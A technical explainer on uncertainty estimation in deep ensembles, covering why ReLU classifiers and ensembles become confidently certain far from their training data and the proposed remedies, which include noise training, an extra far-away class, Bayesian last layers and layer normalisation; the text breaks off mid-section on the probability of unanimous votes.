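# Why Deep Ensembles Can Agree Confidently Far from Their Training Data

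## What disagreement between ensemble members measures

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks, called members, that share an architecture and a training set but start from different random weights. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' predictions. Engineers use deep ensembles partly because this average tends to be more accurate than a single network's prediction, and partly because the spread among the members' predictions gives some indication of how far to trust the result. Members should agree where the training examples determine the answer and differ elsewhere. However, sometimes every member gives the same wrong answer with near-certainty far from the training data, where the spread should be large.

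Uncertainty about a prediction has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome itself. For example, the next toss of a fair coin stays unpredictable however many earlier tosses we have seen. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Predictions about a bent coin that nobody has tossed also have this kind of uncertainty, since a few hundred tosses would reveal the coin's bias. People who use deep ensembles usually treat disagreement, meaning how much the members' predictions differ at one input, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

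### How the ensemble is built

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed the method as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks that needs less computation. Bayesian networks learn a whole probability distribution over weights and are harder to train. A deep ensemble consists of several networks, five by default, each initialised at random and trained independently on the full data set in its own random order. The training loss should be lowest, on average, when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, as is the case for the usual cross-entropy loss for classifiers. In classification, the ensemble averages the networks' class probabilities. In regression, each network outputs a mean and a variance, and the ensemble's prediction is an equal mixture of the resulting bell curves. An optional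 step adds slightly perturbed copies of the training inputs to smooth the predictions.

The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their starting weights and the order in which they see the training data. An older technique, bagging, also trains each member on its own random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made results worse, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and that different starting weights gave the members enough variety without it. Training from different seeds tends to end in separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) gives this as the usual explanation for the method's success. The survey still treats deep ensembles as the field's de facto gold standard.

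The spread among such networks can reflect ignorance because the training loss depends only on their outputs at the training inputs. Five networks that all reach a low loss must give similar outputs there, whatever their weights. The loss imposes no direct constraint elsewhere, so networks with different weights can give different outputs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues illustrated this with 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³. An ensemble of five networks improved on a single network, most visibly at inputs far from the points.

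Ensemble members are free to differ away from the training data, but they will not necessarily do so. Every training method has an inductive bias, a preference for some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Members of a deep ensemble share their architecture, data and optimiser, and hence most of that bias. If it leads them all to extrapolate in the same way, they will agree even where the data do not determine the answer. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) presents growing disagreement away from the data as a goal, achievable with a suitable prior (the distribution over weights assumed before seeing any data), rather than a guarantee. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) notes that demonstrations of this growing disagreement tend to use toy data with few dimensions.

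A deep ensemble trains every member on the same examples, so disagreement between members leaves out how much a network would change if it were trained on a fresh sample from the same source. That variation is also part of epistemic uncertainty. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured both the part due to resampling the data and the part due to training randomness by training ensembles on many randomly reweighted versions of a data set. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the resampling part was on average only 11% as large as the training-randomness part. The figure was 30% on the much larger ImageNet photograph collection, 37% on news articles and 66% on a skin-lesion set with 900 training images. An ordinary deep ensemble tracked the training-randomness part closely. These results are decent support for reading disagreement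 as epistemic uncertainty on a task's own test data. They do not establish that this reading holds for other kinds of input, because the supporting theory assumes that the model class contains the true function, which Jain and Bates call a tenuous assumption for deep networks.

### Splitting the total into two parts

The usual formulas divide the total uncertainty of an ensemble's prediction into an average over the members and a remainder due to their disagreement. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, derived one version from variance and another from entropy. For a deep ensemble that predicts a number, the variance version is

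$$\mathrm{Var}[y \mid x] \;=\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x) \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\bigr)^2 .$$

Here x is the input, y the outcome, and M the number of members. Member m predicts the mean μₘ(x) and the noise variance σₘ²(x), and μ̄(x) is the average of the M means. The first term, the mean of the variances, is the aleatoric part. The second, the variance of the means, is the epistemic part, also called the ensemble variance. If five members predict means of 10, 14, 20, 26 and 30, the ensemble variance is 54.4. If all five predict 20, the ensemble variance is zero, whether or not 20 is correct.

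A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and there the standard measure of uncertainty is entropy:

$$H(p) \;=\; -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \ln p_c ,$$

where p is the list of probabilities, p_c the probability of class c, and C the number of classes. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln C, when all classes are equally likely. Write pₘ for member m's probabilities at the input x and p̄ for their average over the members. Then

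$$H(\bar p) \;=\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) \;+\; I .$$

The left side is the total uncertainty, and the average entropy of the members is the aleatoric part. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the predicted class and the member that predicts it. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) uses it in this sense, as the amount by which learning which member made the prediction would reduce uncertainty about the class, on average. When all members give the same probabilities, knowing the member doesn't help, so I is zero. Mutual information also equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each member's prediction and the ensemble's, where the divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

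Many papers motivate the entropy version by treating the members as samples from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution over weights given the data. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) points out that the arithmetic does not need this interpretation. The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" do need some interpretation, though, as two recent papers show. The pathology paper uses a training loss that rewards agreement between networks, and proves that lowering this loss also lowers an upper bound on the mutual information. Disagreement can therefore shrink without new data. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026), a study of brain scans, warns that lower image quality, which adds aleatoric noise, can also raise disagreement if the poor images depart further from some members' training data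 than from others'.

### Five members and two classes

To see what mutual information can and cannot separate, suppose five ensemble members each assign a probability to class A and the remaining probability to class B.

| Members' probabilities for class A | Average | Total entropy (nats) | Average entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
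| All five at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Three at 0.99, two at 0.01 | 0.598 | 0.674 | 0.056 | 0.62 |

When three members give nearly all their probability to A and two give nearly all of theirs to B, each member's prediction has little entropy, but their average is close to even. Almost all of the average's entropy is then mutual information. Malinin and colleagues want this pattern on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning those unlike the training data.

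Mutual information is zero when all members give the same probabilities, whether they are uncertain or confident. If all five give each of two classes a probability of 0.5, they share the same doubt, which is appropriate where the classes really do overlap. Mutual information does not measure this doubt, but the total entropy does, and here it is 0.693, the highest possible value for two classes. If all five give the same class a probability of 0.99, the total entropy is low too. The ensemble is working as intended if the data justify that confidence. Otherwise, the result is confident agreement, in which all members put nearly all their probability on the same class, or predict nearly the same number, without support from the data. The five outputs are the same whether or not the confidence is justified, so no formula that uses only those outputs can distinguish the two cases.

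This limits how much a better formula could help. Mutual information does have known faults. Gillis and Trappenberg describe one, identified by Wimmer and colleagues, in which the measure stays low when members make different but uncertain predictions. In the two-class example, three members at 0.7 and two at 0.3 favour opposite classes, yet their mutual information is only about 0.08 nats. Several recent papers use other measures instead. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses the variance of the members' probabilities for each class, which avoids some of the theoretical objections. Others compare the members pair by pair. In regression, members can predict equal means but differently shaped distributions, a difference that variance can miss but mutual information detects, according to *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal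 Regression Active Learning* (2026). All of these measures are zero when the members' predictions are identical, so changing the measure can only make existing disagreement easier to detect.

### Two meanings of "far"

An input can be far from the training data in the size of its values or in kind, and these two senses are largely unrelated. Multiplying every pixel value in an image by 10, then by 1,000, and so on produces inputs that are far in size. They lie along a ray, a straight path from the origin out to infinity. A photograph of a frog is new in kind to a network that has learned only to read house numbers, even though its pixel values lie in the same range and the image has the same dimensions.

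Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles on inputs beyond the range of the training data and on unknown classes. Their curve-fitting example moves outward along a line, past the observed points. In their image experiments, they trained on handwritten digits and tested on letters, trained on house numbers and tested on the object photographs of CIFAR-10, and trained on dogs and tested on images of other things. In these experiments they mainly reported the total entropy, which rose on the unknown classes as they added members. The handwriting test also includes a small instance of agreement on unfamiliar inputs, as the members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like the digit 1.

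Mathematicians can prove a good deal about how a network behaves along a ray. For ReLU classifiers, which are built from units that output max(0, z), confidence typically climbs towards certainty as the input moves outward. But real cameras don't produce inputs this extreme, such as an image a million times too bright. Xia and Bouganis define unfamiliar inputs as those whose true class is not in the training set, and most benchmarks follow a similar rule. How a network responds to these inputs depends on the features it has learned, which theorems about rays don't cover.

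### A yardstick and two scores

To call an ensemble's disagreement too small, one needs some idea of how large it should be. A Gaussian process (GP) is the usual standard of comparison. It is a probability distribution over functions, specified by a kernel k(x, x′) that states how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together before any data arrive. With a distance-based kernel this link fades to zero as the inputs move apart. After n training examples, the variance of the function at a new input x is

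$$v(x) \;=\; k(x,x) \;-\; \mathbf{k}_x^{\top}\,(K+\sigma^2 I_n)^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}_x ,$$

where **k**ₓ lists the kernel values between x and each training input (⊤ turns this column into a row), K holds the kernel values among the training inputs themselves, σ² is the noise variance and Iₙ the n-by-n identity matrix. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction due to the data. Far from every training input the entries of **k**ₓ approach zero, the reduction disappears, and the variance returns to its prior level. With a single noise-free training point and the common bell-shaped kernel, the variance is zero at the point, 63% of the prior level at a distance of one length scale (the kernel's unit of distance), and 98% at two.

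Unlike a Gaussian process (GP), a deep ensemble has no variance term that depends on distance from the training data. Its variance is just the spread of its five members' predictions. The GP is a demanding standard, but its uncertainty is only as good as its measure of distance. Measured pixel by pixel, an image of a frog may be no further from an image of a house number than another house number is, so a GP on raw pixels handles scaled-up images much better than new kinds of object.

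Researchers can't specify the correct uncertainty for images, so they test how well uncertainty scores separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. They mix the two kinds of input, score each one, and flag those above a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the result over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR@95 uses a single threshold. If unfamiliar inputs count as the positives, FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones, so lower is better. Some papers count familiar inputs as the positives instead, so FPR@95 figures from different papers are not always comparable.

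When inputs are ranked by mutual information, confident agreement on unfamiliar inputs lowers both metrics, because those inputs then rank among the most familiar. But both metrics depend only on the order of the inputs, not on the size of the uncertainty. Kirsch gives the example of networks trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing. With wider networks, the average gap in uncertainty between digits and clothing shrank while AUROC rose slightly. A threshold in nats, set on the narrower networks to flag unfamiliar inputs, could therefore miss clothing when applied to the wider ones, even though the ranking still separates it from digits.

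## Why a ReLU classifier grows certain far from its data

A classifier's confidence at an input is the largest probability it assigns to any class. As an input moves outward along a ray, the class probabilities should ideally become equal, because no training examples lie that far out. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU classifier's confidence almost always tends to 1 instead. The proof depends only on the kind of function a ReLU network computes, so a larger or cleaner training set doesn't remove the problem.

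### A function made of affine pieces

In a ReLU unit's output, max(0, z), the z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. The unit is on when z is positive, and z then passes through unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once we fix which units are on, every layer just applies an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant. Several affine maps in a row make another affine map. So for all inputs that switch on the same units, the network computes

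$$f(x) = Vx + a ,$$

where V is a matrix with one row per class and a is a list of constants.

Inputs that switch on a different set of units have a different V and a, so the network as a whole is piecewise affine. Each hidden unit restricts the inputs in a region to one side of a flat boundary, which makes the region convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ on-off patterns, so the number of regions is finite, though it can be very large. Convolutions, residual connections and pooling preserve this structure.

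The function max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) is an example with two units. It is zero up to x = 0, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and then falls with slope −1. The last piece continues in a straight line, so the value at x = 50 is −48. If all the training data lie between 0 and 2, the loss does not depend directly on that value.

More data does not change this. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted y = x² with networks of twelve hidden units, using between 5 and 150 training points. The error fell by a factor of about eight, but the number of kinks the networks used rose only from 10 to 12, the maximum for twelve units. The extra points mainly moved the kinks to better places inside the training range, and outside that range the function still continued in a straight line.

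### The last region on a ray

A ray consists of the points tx, where x is fixed and t grows. It may cross many regions, but it cannot re-enter one it has left, because each region is convex and so contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Since there are finitely many regions, beyond some value of t the ray stays in a single region, where V and a are constant.

In that last region, the classifier's raw score for class k, called its logit, is t(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ is row k of V. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Let k* be the class with the largest vₖ·x. Its probability is

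$$p_{k^*}(tx) \;=\; \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq k^*}\exp\bigl(-t\,(v_{k^*}-v_k)\cdot x-(a_{k^*}-a_k)\bigr)} .$$

Every (v_{k*} − vₖ)·x is positive, so every exponential shrinks to zero and the probability tends to 1. The constants aₖ can only delay this.

Hein and colleagues state the result for networks in which no region's V has two identical rows. For almost every x, the probability of some class then tends to 1 along the ray. The exceptions are exact ties, where two different rows give the same largest score, and these inputs have zero total volume. Identical rows would matter more, because they would keep two logits a fixed distance apart along the ray, and if those two were the largest, neither class's probability could tend to 1. The researchers find identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant, which could happen if every unit in some layer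 were off throughout an outer region. They also wrote that nobody knew how to make training produce identical rows in all the outer regions.

With two classes, the formula reduces to the logistic function σ(g) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g is the gap between the logits. If the gap is 0.5t, the confidence is 0.73 at t = 2, 0.993 at t = 10 and 0.99995 at t = 20. The gap grows because the input moves away from the decision boundary, where the two classes are equally likely, and the softmax converts that distance into confidence in one class. Each member of an ensemble of ReLU classifiers becomes certain separately, so the ensemble shows uncertainty only if its members choose different classes.

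Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant chosen on held-out data. In the example, dividing by 5 reduces the gap to 0.1t, so confidence reaches 0.993 at t = 50 instead of t = 10, but it still approaches 1 as t grows. Refusing to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, because inputs far from the data get some of the highest confidence.

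### A classifier that does become uncertain

Not every classifier behaves like this. A radial basis function (RBF) network scores class k with a sum of bumps centred on the training points x₁, …, x_N:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{N}\alpha_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2} .$$

The weights αₖₗ come from training, and γ sets how quickly a bump fades with distance. Far from all the training points every logit is near zero, so the classes are almost equally likely. Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training point, K the number of classes, and A the largest value, over all pairs of classes, of the summed absolute differences between their weights. No two logits can then differ by more than A·exp(−γr²). Every class probability therefore lies within ε of 1/K whenever

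$$r^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{A}{\ln(1+K\varepsilon)}\right) .$$

For ten classes with γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, this distance is about 2.64. Raising A to 10,000 increases it only to 3.40. Hein and colleagues called obtaining a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem. Some later designs place an RBF layer on top of a network's learned features, but the guarantee then applies to distances between features rather than inputs.

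### What happens within the range of real images

The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values usually run from 0 to 1. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values above 1, but when the researchers projected them back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on 98.7% to 99.9% of them.

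Confidence on unscaled images was lower but still far too high. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.80 on house numbers and 0.83 on blurred noise, compared with 0.95 on its own test images. An even split among its ten classes would give each class 0.1. The team also created adversarial noise by searching for the changes to each noise image that raised confidence the most, while changing no pixel by more than 0.3. Networks trained on each of the four data sets had an average confidence of 1.000 on these images, which still looked like noise. The theorem does not explain the high confidence on house numbers, because their pixel values are no larger than those of the training images.

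### Training on noise

One possible fix is to add noise images to the training set and penalise confidence on them. Hein and colleagues tested two versions. Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) fills half of each training batch with noise images and adds the logarithm of the largest class probability on them to the loss. This penalty is lowest when all classes are equally likely. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) applies the same penalty to adversarial noise, which it finds by running an optimiser for 40 steps on each noise image.

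The average confidence of the resulting networks was as follows.

| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| Digits | Clothing | 0.654 | 0.373 | 0.239 |
| Digits | Letters | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.752 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
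| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

CEDA lowers confidence on noise images but not on the points immediately around them, while ACET lowers it on both. ACET also lowers confidence on some images that look very different from the training set, such as house numbers for the CIFAR-10 network. It has little effect on images from other datasets that resemble the training set. Confidence on CIFAR-100 did not change, and confidence on letters fell only slightly. Test error stayed about the same.

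An ACET network is still a ReLU network, so the theorem still applies. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose to 3 × 10¹⁵ for digits, which is effectively infinite. For CIFAR-10 it rose to only 45.3, and for CIFAR-100 it remained at 9.9. Training on noise can therefore push the overconfident region outward, sometimes very far, but cannot remove it.

### An extra class that dominates at a distance

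Another approach adds a class for unfamiliar inputs and trains it on a separate collection of images. An ordinary extra class has a logit that grows in proportion to t, like all the others. Another class can have a steeper slope along a given ray, so there is no guarantee that the extra class will win. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, changed the formula for its logit to

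$$z_{\text{extra}}(x)=\sum_j w_j\,G_j(x)^2+b, \qquad w_j>0,$$

where the Gⱼ(x) are the features that feed the last layer. When the features grow in proportion to t, the ordinary logits grow at most like t, but this one grows like t². The extra class must win eventually.

The value of t at which the extra class's logit becomes the largest depends on the weights. Suppose the largest ordinary logit is 2t and the extra logit is 0.01t². At t = 100 the ordinary logit is 200 and the extra logit is 100, so the network is still practically certain of the ordinary class. The logits are equal at t = 200, and by t = 400 the extra logit is 1,600 and the ordinary one is 800. The researchers proved that, for almost every input to a ReLU network, the extra class has the highest probability in the limit as t grows. This result also requires a condition similar to Hein and colleagues' condition on identical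 rows.

Rashid and colleagues tested their method, PreLoad, on noise images multiplied by 10,000 and on noise images shifted by 10,000 units in a random direction. They counted familiar images as positives, so FPR@95 here is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar. PreLoad scored 0% in every case. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with Outlier Exposure, which resembles CEDA but uses real images instead of noise, let all the noise images pass. The ordinary extra class gave erratic results. On digits, for example, it caught all the scaled noise but almost none of the shifted noise.

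On pictures and noise of normal size, the squared features made little difference. Averaged over six unfamiliar data sets, FPR@95 for CIFAR-10 was 51.1% with ordinary training, 5.7% with the ordinary extra class and 6.0% with PreLoad. Most of the gain over ordinary training probably comes from the 300,000 additional training images that both extra-class methods used. PreLoad therefore needs a good collection of unfamiliar images, and its guarantee does not cover inputs of normal size unlike any in that collection.

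*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) uses a related construction that combines the classifier with a second ReLU network, which separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The combined model's confidence provably decreases as inputs move away from the data.

### A Gaussian over the weights

The repairs so far keep a single value for each weight. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) replaces these values with a Gaussian distribution and averages the predictions over it. The paper mostly uses a Laplace approximation, which centres the Gaussian on the weights of an already trained network and makes it wide in directions where changing the weights barely affects the training objective. Applying this to the last layer alone is enough for the paper's main result, which concerns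 binary classifiers.

When the weights are Gaussian, the logit at an input is approximately Gaussian too, with some mean m and variance v. A standard approximation for the average probability is

$$p \;\approx\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right) .$$

A large variance brings the probability closer to 0.5, because some plausible weights then favour one class and some the other. In the last region of a ray, the features are affine in t. The mean logit therefore grows like st, for some slope s, which we can take to be positive. The standard deviation, which is also a matter of weights multiplied by features, grows like τt. Substituting both gives

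$$\frac{st}{\sqrt{1+\pi\tau^2t^2/8}}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{s}{\tau\sqrt{\pi/8}} \qquad\text{as } t\to\infty .$$

The growth in the numerator and denominator cancels, so confidence now levels off between 0.5 and 1. If s = τ, the limit is σ(1.596), or about 0.83. If τ is twice as large as s, it is 0.69.

The variance of the prior over the weights affects τ. Raising this variance lowers confidence far from the data, but also on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues chose a value that balanced the two effects, using noise images as examples of unfamiliar inputs. They then tested binary classifiers on noise multiplied by 100. For a classifier that separates two CIFAR-10 classes, average confidence on this noise fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, close to the ideal 50%. Average confidence on its own test images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%. Accuracy does not change under the approximation above,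 because the decision boundary stays the same.

The proof covers only two classes, and experimental results with more classes were mixed. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method reduced average confidence to 17.4% for CIFAR-10 and 5.9% for CIFAR-100, but confidence remained at 99.9% for the ten handwritten digits. A Laplace approximation over all layers, which takes more computation, reduced the figure for digits to 55.6%, still far above the 10% that an even split across the ten classes would give.

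### Why the variance must outgrow t²

Confidence falls to 0.5 only if m/√v shrinks to zero. Since m grows like t, the variance v must grow faster than t². A last layer with finitely many ReLU features cannot do this, because its variance is quadratic in features that are affine in t.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, added the missing variance with infinitely many ReLU features. In one dimension, imagine features max(0, x − c) with kinks c at every point from zero outward, each with its own small random weight. At x, only the features whose kinks lie between 0 and x are on. Each contributes a variance proportional to (x − c)², and the total is proportional to

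$$\int_0^x (x-c)^2\,dc=\frac{x^3}{3} .$$

The total variance grows cubically with distance because moving further out both increases each feature and switches on new ones. Together the features form a Gaussian process with mean zero, which the researchers add to the trained network's output. Once the data are centred and scaled, the process has negligible variance near them, so the network's original predictions there barely change.

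With m = t and the old variance v = t², confidence settles at 0.83 as t grows. Adding t³/3 to the variance lowers confidence to 0.68 at t = 10 and 0.57 at t = 100, and it approaches 0.5 as t grows further. For C classes, Kristiadi and colleagues used a linear approximation of the network and a multi-class version of the formula above to prove that every class probability tends to 1/C. In their experiments with scaled test images, including digits, confidence reached 1/C at fairly small scaling factors.

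This fixes the problem in the limit but guarantees little about unfamiliar pictures of ordinary size. The researchers therefore extended the method to the hidden layers, so that inputs with unusual features also receive extra variance. When they tuned the added variance on outlier images, FPR@95 averaged over five unfamiliar data sets fell from 24.8% to 3.6% for digits, but only from 69.5% to 63.0% for CIFAR-100. This tuning slightly worsened calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, on familiar images. Each layer has only one setting for how much variance to add, so the setting cannot be high for outliers and low for nearby training data.

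### Time, smooth activations and transformers

Most inputs, such as pixels, have natural limits, but time keeps increasing. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) extends the theorem to cases where only some of the input's coordinates grow. Its model predicts the stage of a patient's disease from a brain scan, a date and the patient's history. If the scan is fixed, its contribution to the first layer is constant, which leaves a ReLU network whose only input is time. The original argument then applies as long as the logits have different slopes in time.

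Hoffmann and Klein report that the model already approaches the limit a few years beyond the patient's recorded history, so the result has practical consequences. They trained on data from 2005 to 2008 and tested on data from 2016 onward. Placing a Gaussian over the last-layer weights substantially improved long-term predictions, but the later test sets were small, with 103 observations in total.

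The theorem covers ReLU and other piecewise affine activations, but many current networks use smooth ones. With tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1, the units saturate and the logits level off. In *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a study of binary classifiers, this made probabilities far from the training data settle near 0.8 instead of 1, though they still did not approach 0.5.

GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, flattens out for large negative values but grows almost linearly for large positive ones. A GELU network can still grow on both sides of the data, because a unit with a negative input weight grows in the negative direction. Rocha and colleagues measured a GELU network and found that it diverged on both sides.

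Layer normalisation affects how outputs grow far from the data more than the choice between ReLU and GELU does. It rescales a layer's activations, separately for each input, to a fixed mean and variance, so very large activations produce outputs of ordinary size. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, analysed infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. Adding one such layer anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every training set. This holds for almost all popular activation functions, including GELU. However, the bound increases with the number of training examples, so it can be very loose. The guarantee also depends on how gradient descent behaves, because the researchers showed that other weights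 can fit the training data equally well and give arbitrarily large outputs despite the normalisation.

Most of a transformer's normalisation layers do not bound its output, because residual connections carry the unnormalised signal past them. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, proved that the final normalisation, just before the output layer, does bound it. In their experiments, transformers predicted the values of a polynomial from examples in the prompt. As the inputs grew beyond the training range, the predictions levelled off at fixed values, whatever the examples were. Retraining without the final normalisation removed the bound, but the errors still grew sharply as the polynomials' coefficients grew.

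A transformer classifier with a final normalisation has bounded logits for the same reason, so its confidence cannot tend to 1 along a ray. It can still get very close to 1. For example, if the gap between two logits levels off at 10, the confidence levels off at 0.99995.

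## When all the members extrapolate the same way

Since ReLU classifiers almost always give near-certain predictions far from their training data, an ensemble of them can give an uncertain prediction there only if its members predict different classes. Regression ensembles behave differently because they have no softmax, so this section treats them separately.

### One feature grows and the others stay put

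*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) studies how the usual uncertainty scores behave as a single input feature grows without limit, so that the input moves parallel to a coordinate axis instead of along a ray. This test suits tabular data such as patient records, where one measurement may lie far outside the training range while the rest look ordinary.

Their Theorem 1 applies to deep ensembles of ReLU classifiers, among other methods. It covers four scores: the largest class probability, the variance of the members' probabilities for each class (averaged over the classes), the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the mutual information. As the feature grows and the input moves further from the data, all four scores settle at fixed values.

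As on a ray, each member eventually computes a single affine function Vx + a. The entry of V for class c and feature d is the slope of class c's logit as feature d grows. If V has no zero entries, every logit tends to plus or minus infinity. The softmax flattens exponentially while the logits change only linearly, so the gradient of each class probability shrinks to zero. The four scores depend on the input only through these probabilities, so their gradients also shrink to zero.

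The theorem assumes that no member's V has a zero entry in its last region. Ulmer and Cinà point out that this assumption fails when a decision boundary runs parallel to the axis. An input moving alongside such a boundary never gets further from it, so the member can stay undecided at any distance. In one of their trained networks, about 6.3% of the plotted points lay in a region whose matrix contained a zero.

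A member's confidence depends more on the differences between its slopes than on whether any slope is zero. If a two-class member has slopes of 0 and 3, its confidence in the second class still approaches 1. If both slopes are 3, its confidence stays the same, as it does on a ray when the rows of V are identical. In all of these cases the scores approach fixed values along the path, because each logit is an affine function of the growing feature.

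They illustrated the theorem on the half-moons data set, two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, one for each class. They trained small networks on 500 points and mapped the uncertainty over the surrounding area. A single network, a deep ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout (which gets several predictions from one network by randomly switching units off) all had large, open-ended regions of constant uncertainty, except along the decision boundaries. With dropout, mutual information also stayed low in a tube that extended well past the training points. The tube was weaker for the deep ensemble and almost disappeared for an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages the members to differ. The anchored ensemble's regions of constant uncertainty were also less obvious. These plots of a two-dimensional toy problem suggest that diversity among members helps, but they don't show how much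 diversity a larger problem would need.

Ulmer and Cinà left open whether the result extends to GELU networks, but it probably does. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020), Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda noted that their proof of linear extrapolation in ReLU networks uses only the activation's behaviour at very large positive and negative inputs, where GELU and ReLU coincide.

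### The limit is the entropy of a vote

A fixed score can be high or low, and Theorem 1 does not give its value. Ulmer and Cinà observed that it seemed to depend on how much the members disagree. When every member has become certain of one class, the value follows from the definition of mutual information. Each member's own entropy is then zero, so the average entropy is zero too. The averaged prediction gives class c the probability n_c/M, where n_c is the number of members that chose it. The mutual information therefore tends to

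$$I \;\longrightarrow\; -\sum_{c}\frac{n_c}{M}\ln\frac{n_c}{M} ,$$

which is the entropy of the members' votes. The total entropy has the same limit, since the aleatoric part has vanished. With five members and two classes, only three outcomes are possible.

| Votes | Largest averaged probability | Class variance | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
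| 3–2 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The formula for mutual information does not include distance from the training data, so a reading a hundred times the normal value gets the same score as one a million times the normal value if the votes are the same. If the vote is unanimous, the score is zero, as low as for the clearest training example, and no threshold on it can flag the input. If one of five members disagrees, the score rises to 0.50 nats, which is 72% of the two-class maximum. If one of ten disagrees, it is 0.33 nats.

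### How often the members are unanimous

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and let sₘ be the slope of the gap between member m's logits for A and B as the feature grows. Member m ends up certain of A if sₘ is positive and of B if it is negative. As an illustration, take the slopes to be independent draws from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and let r = μ/τ. The mean represents the tendency that all members get from their common data and architecture, and the standard deviation represents the effect of their different starting weights. The chance that a member votes for A is Φ(r), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, so

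$$P(\text{unanimous}) \;=\; \Phi(r)^M+\Phi(-r)^M .$$

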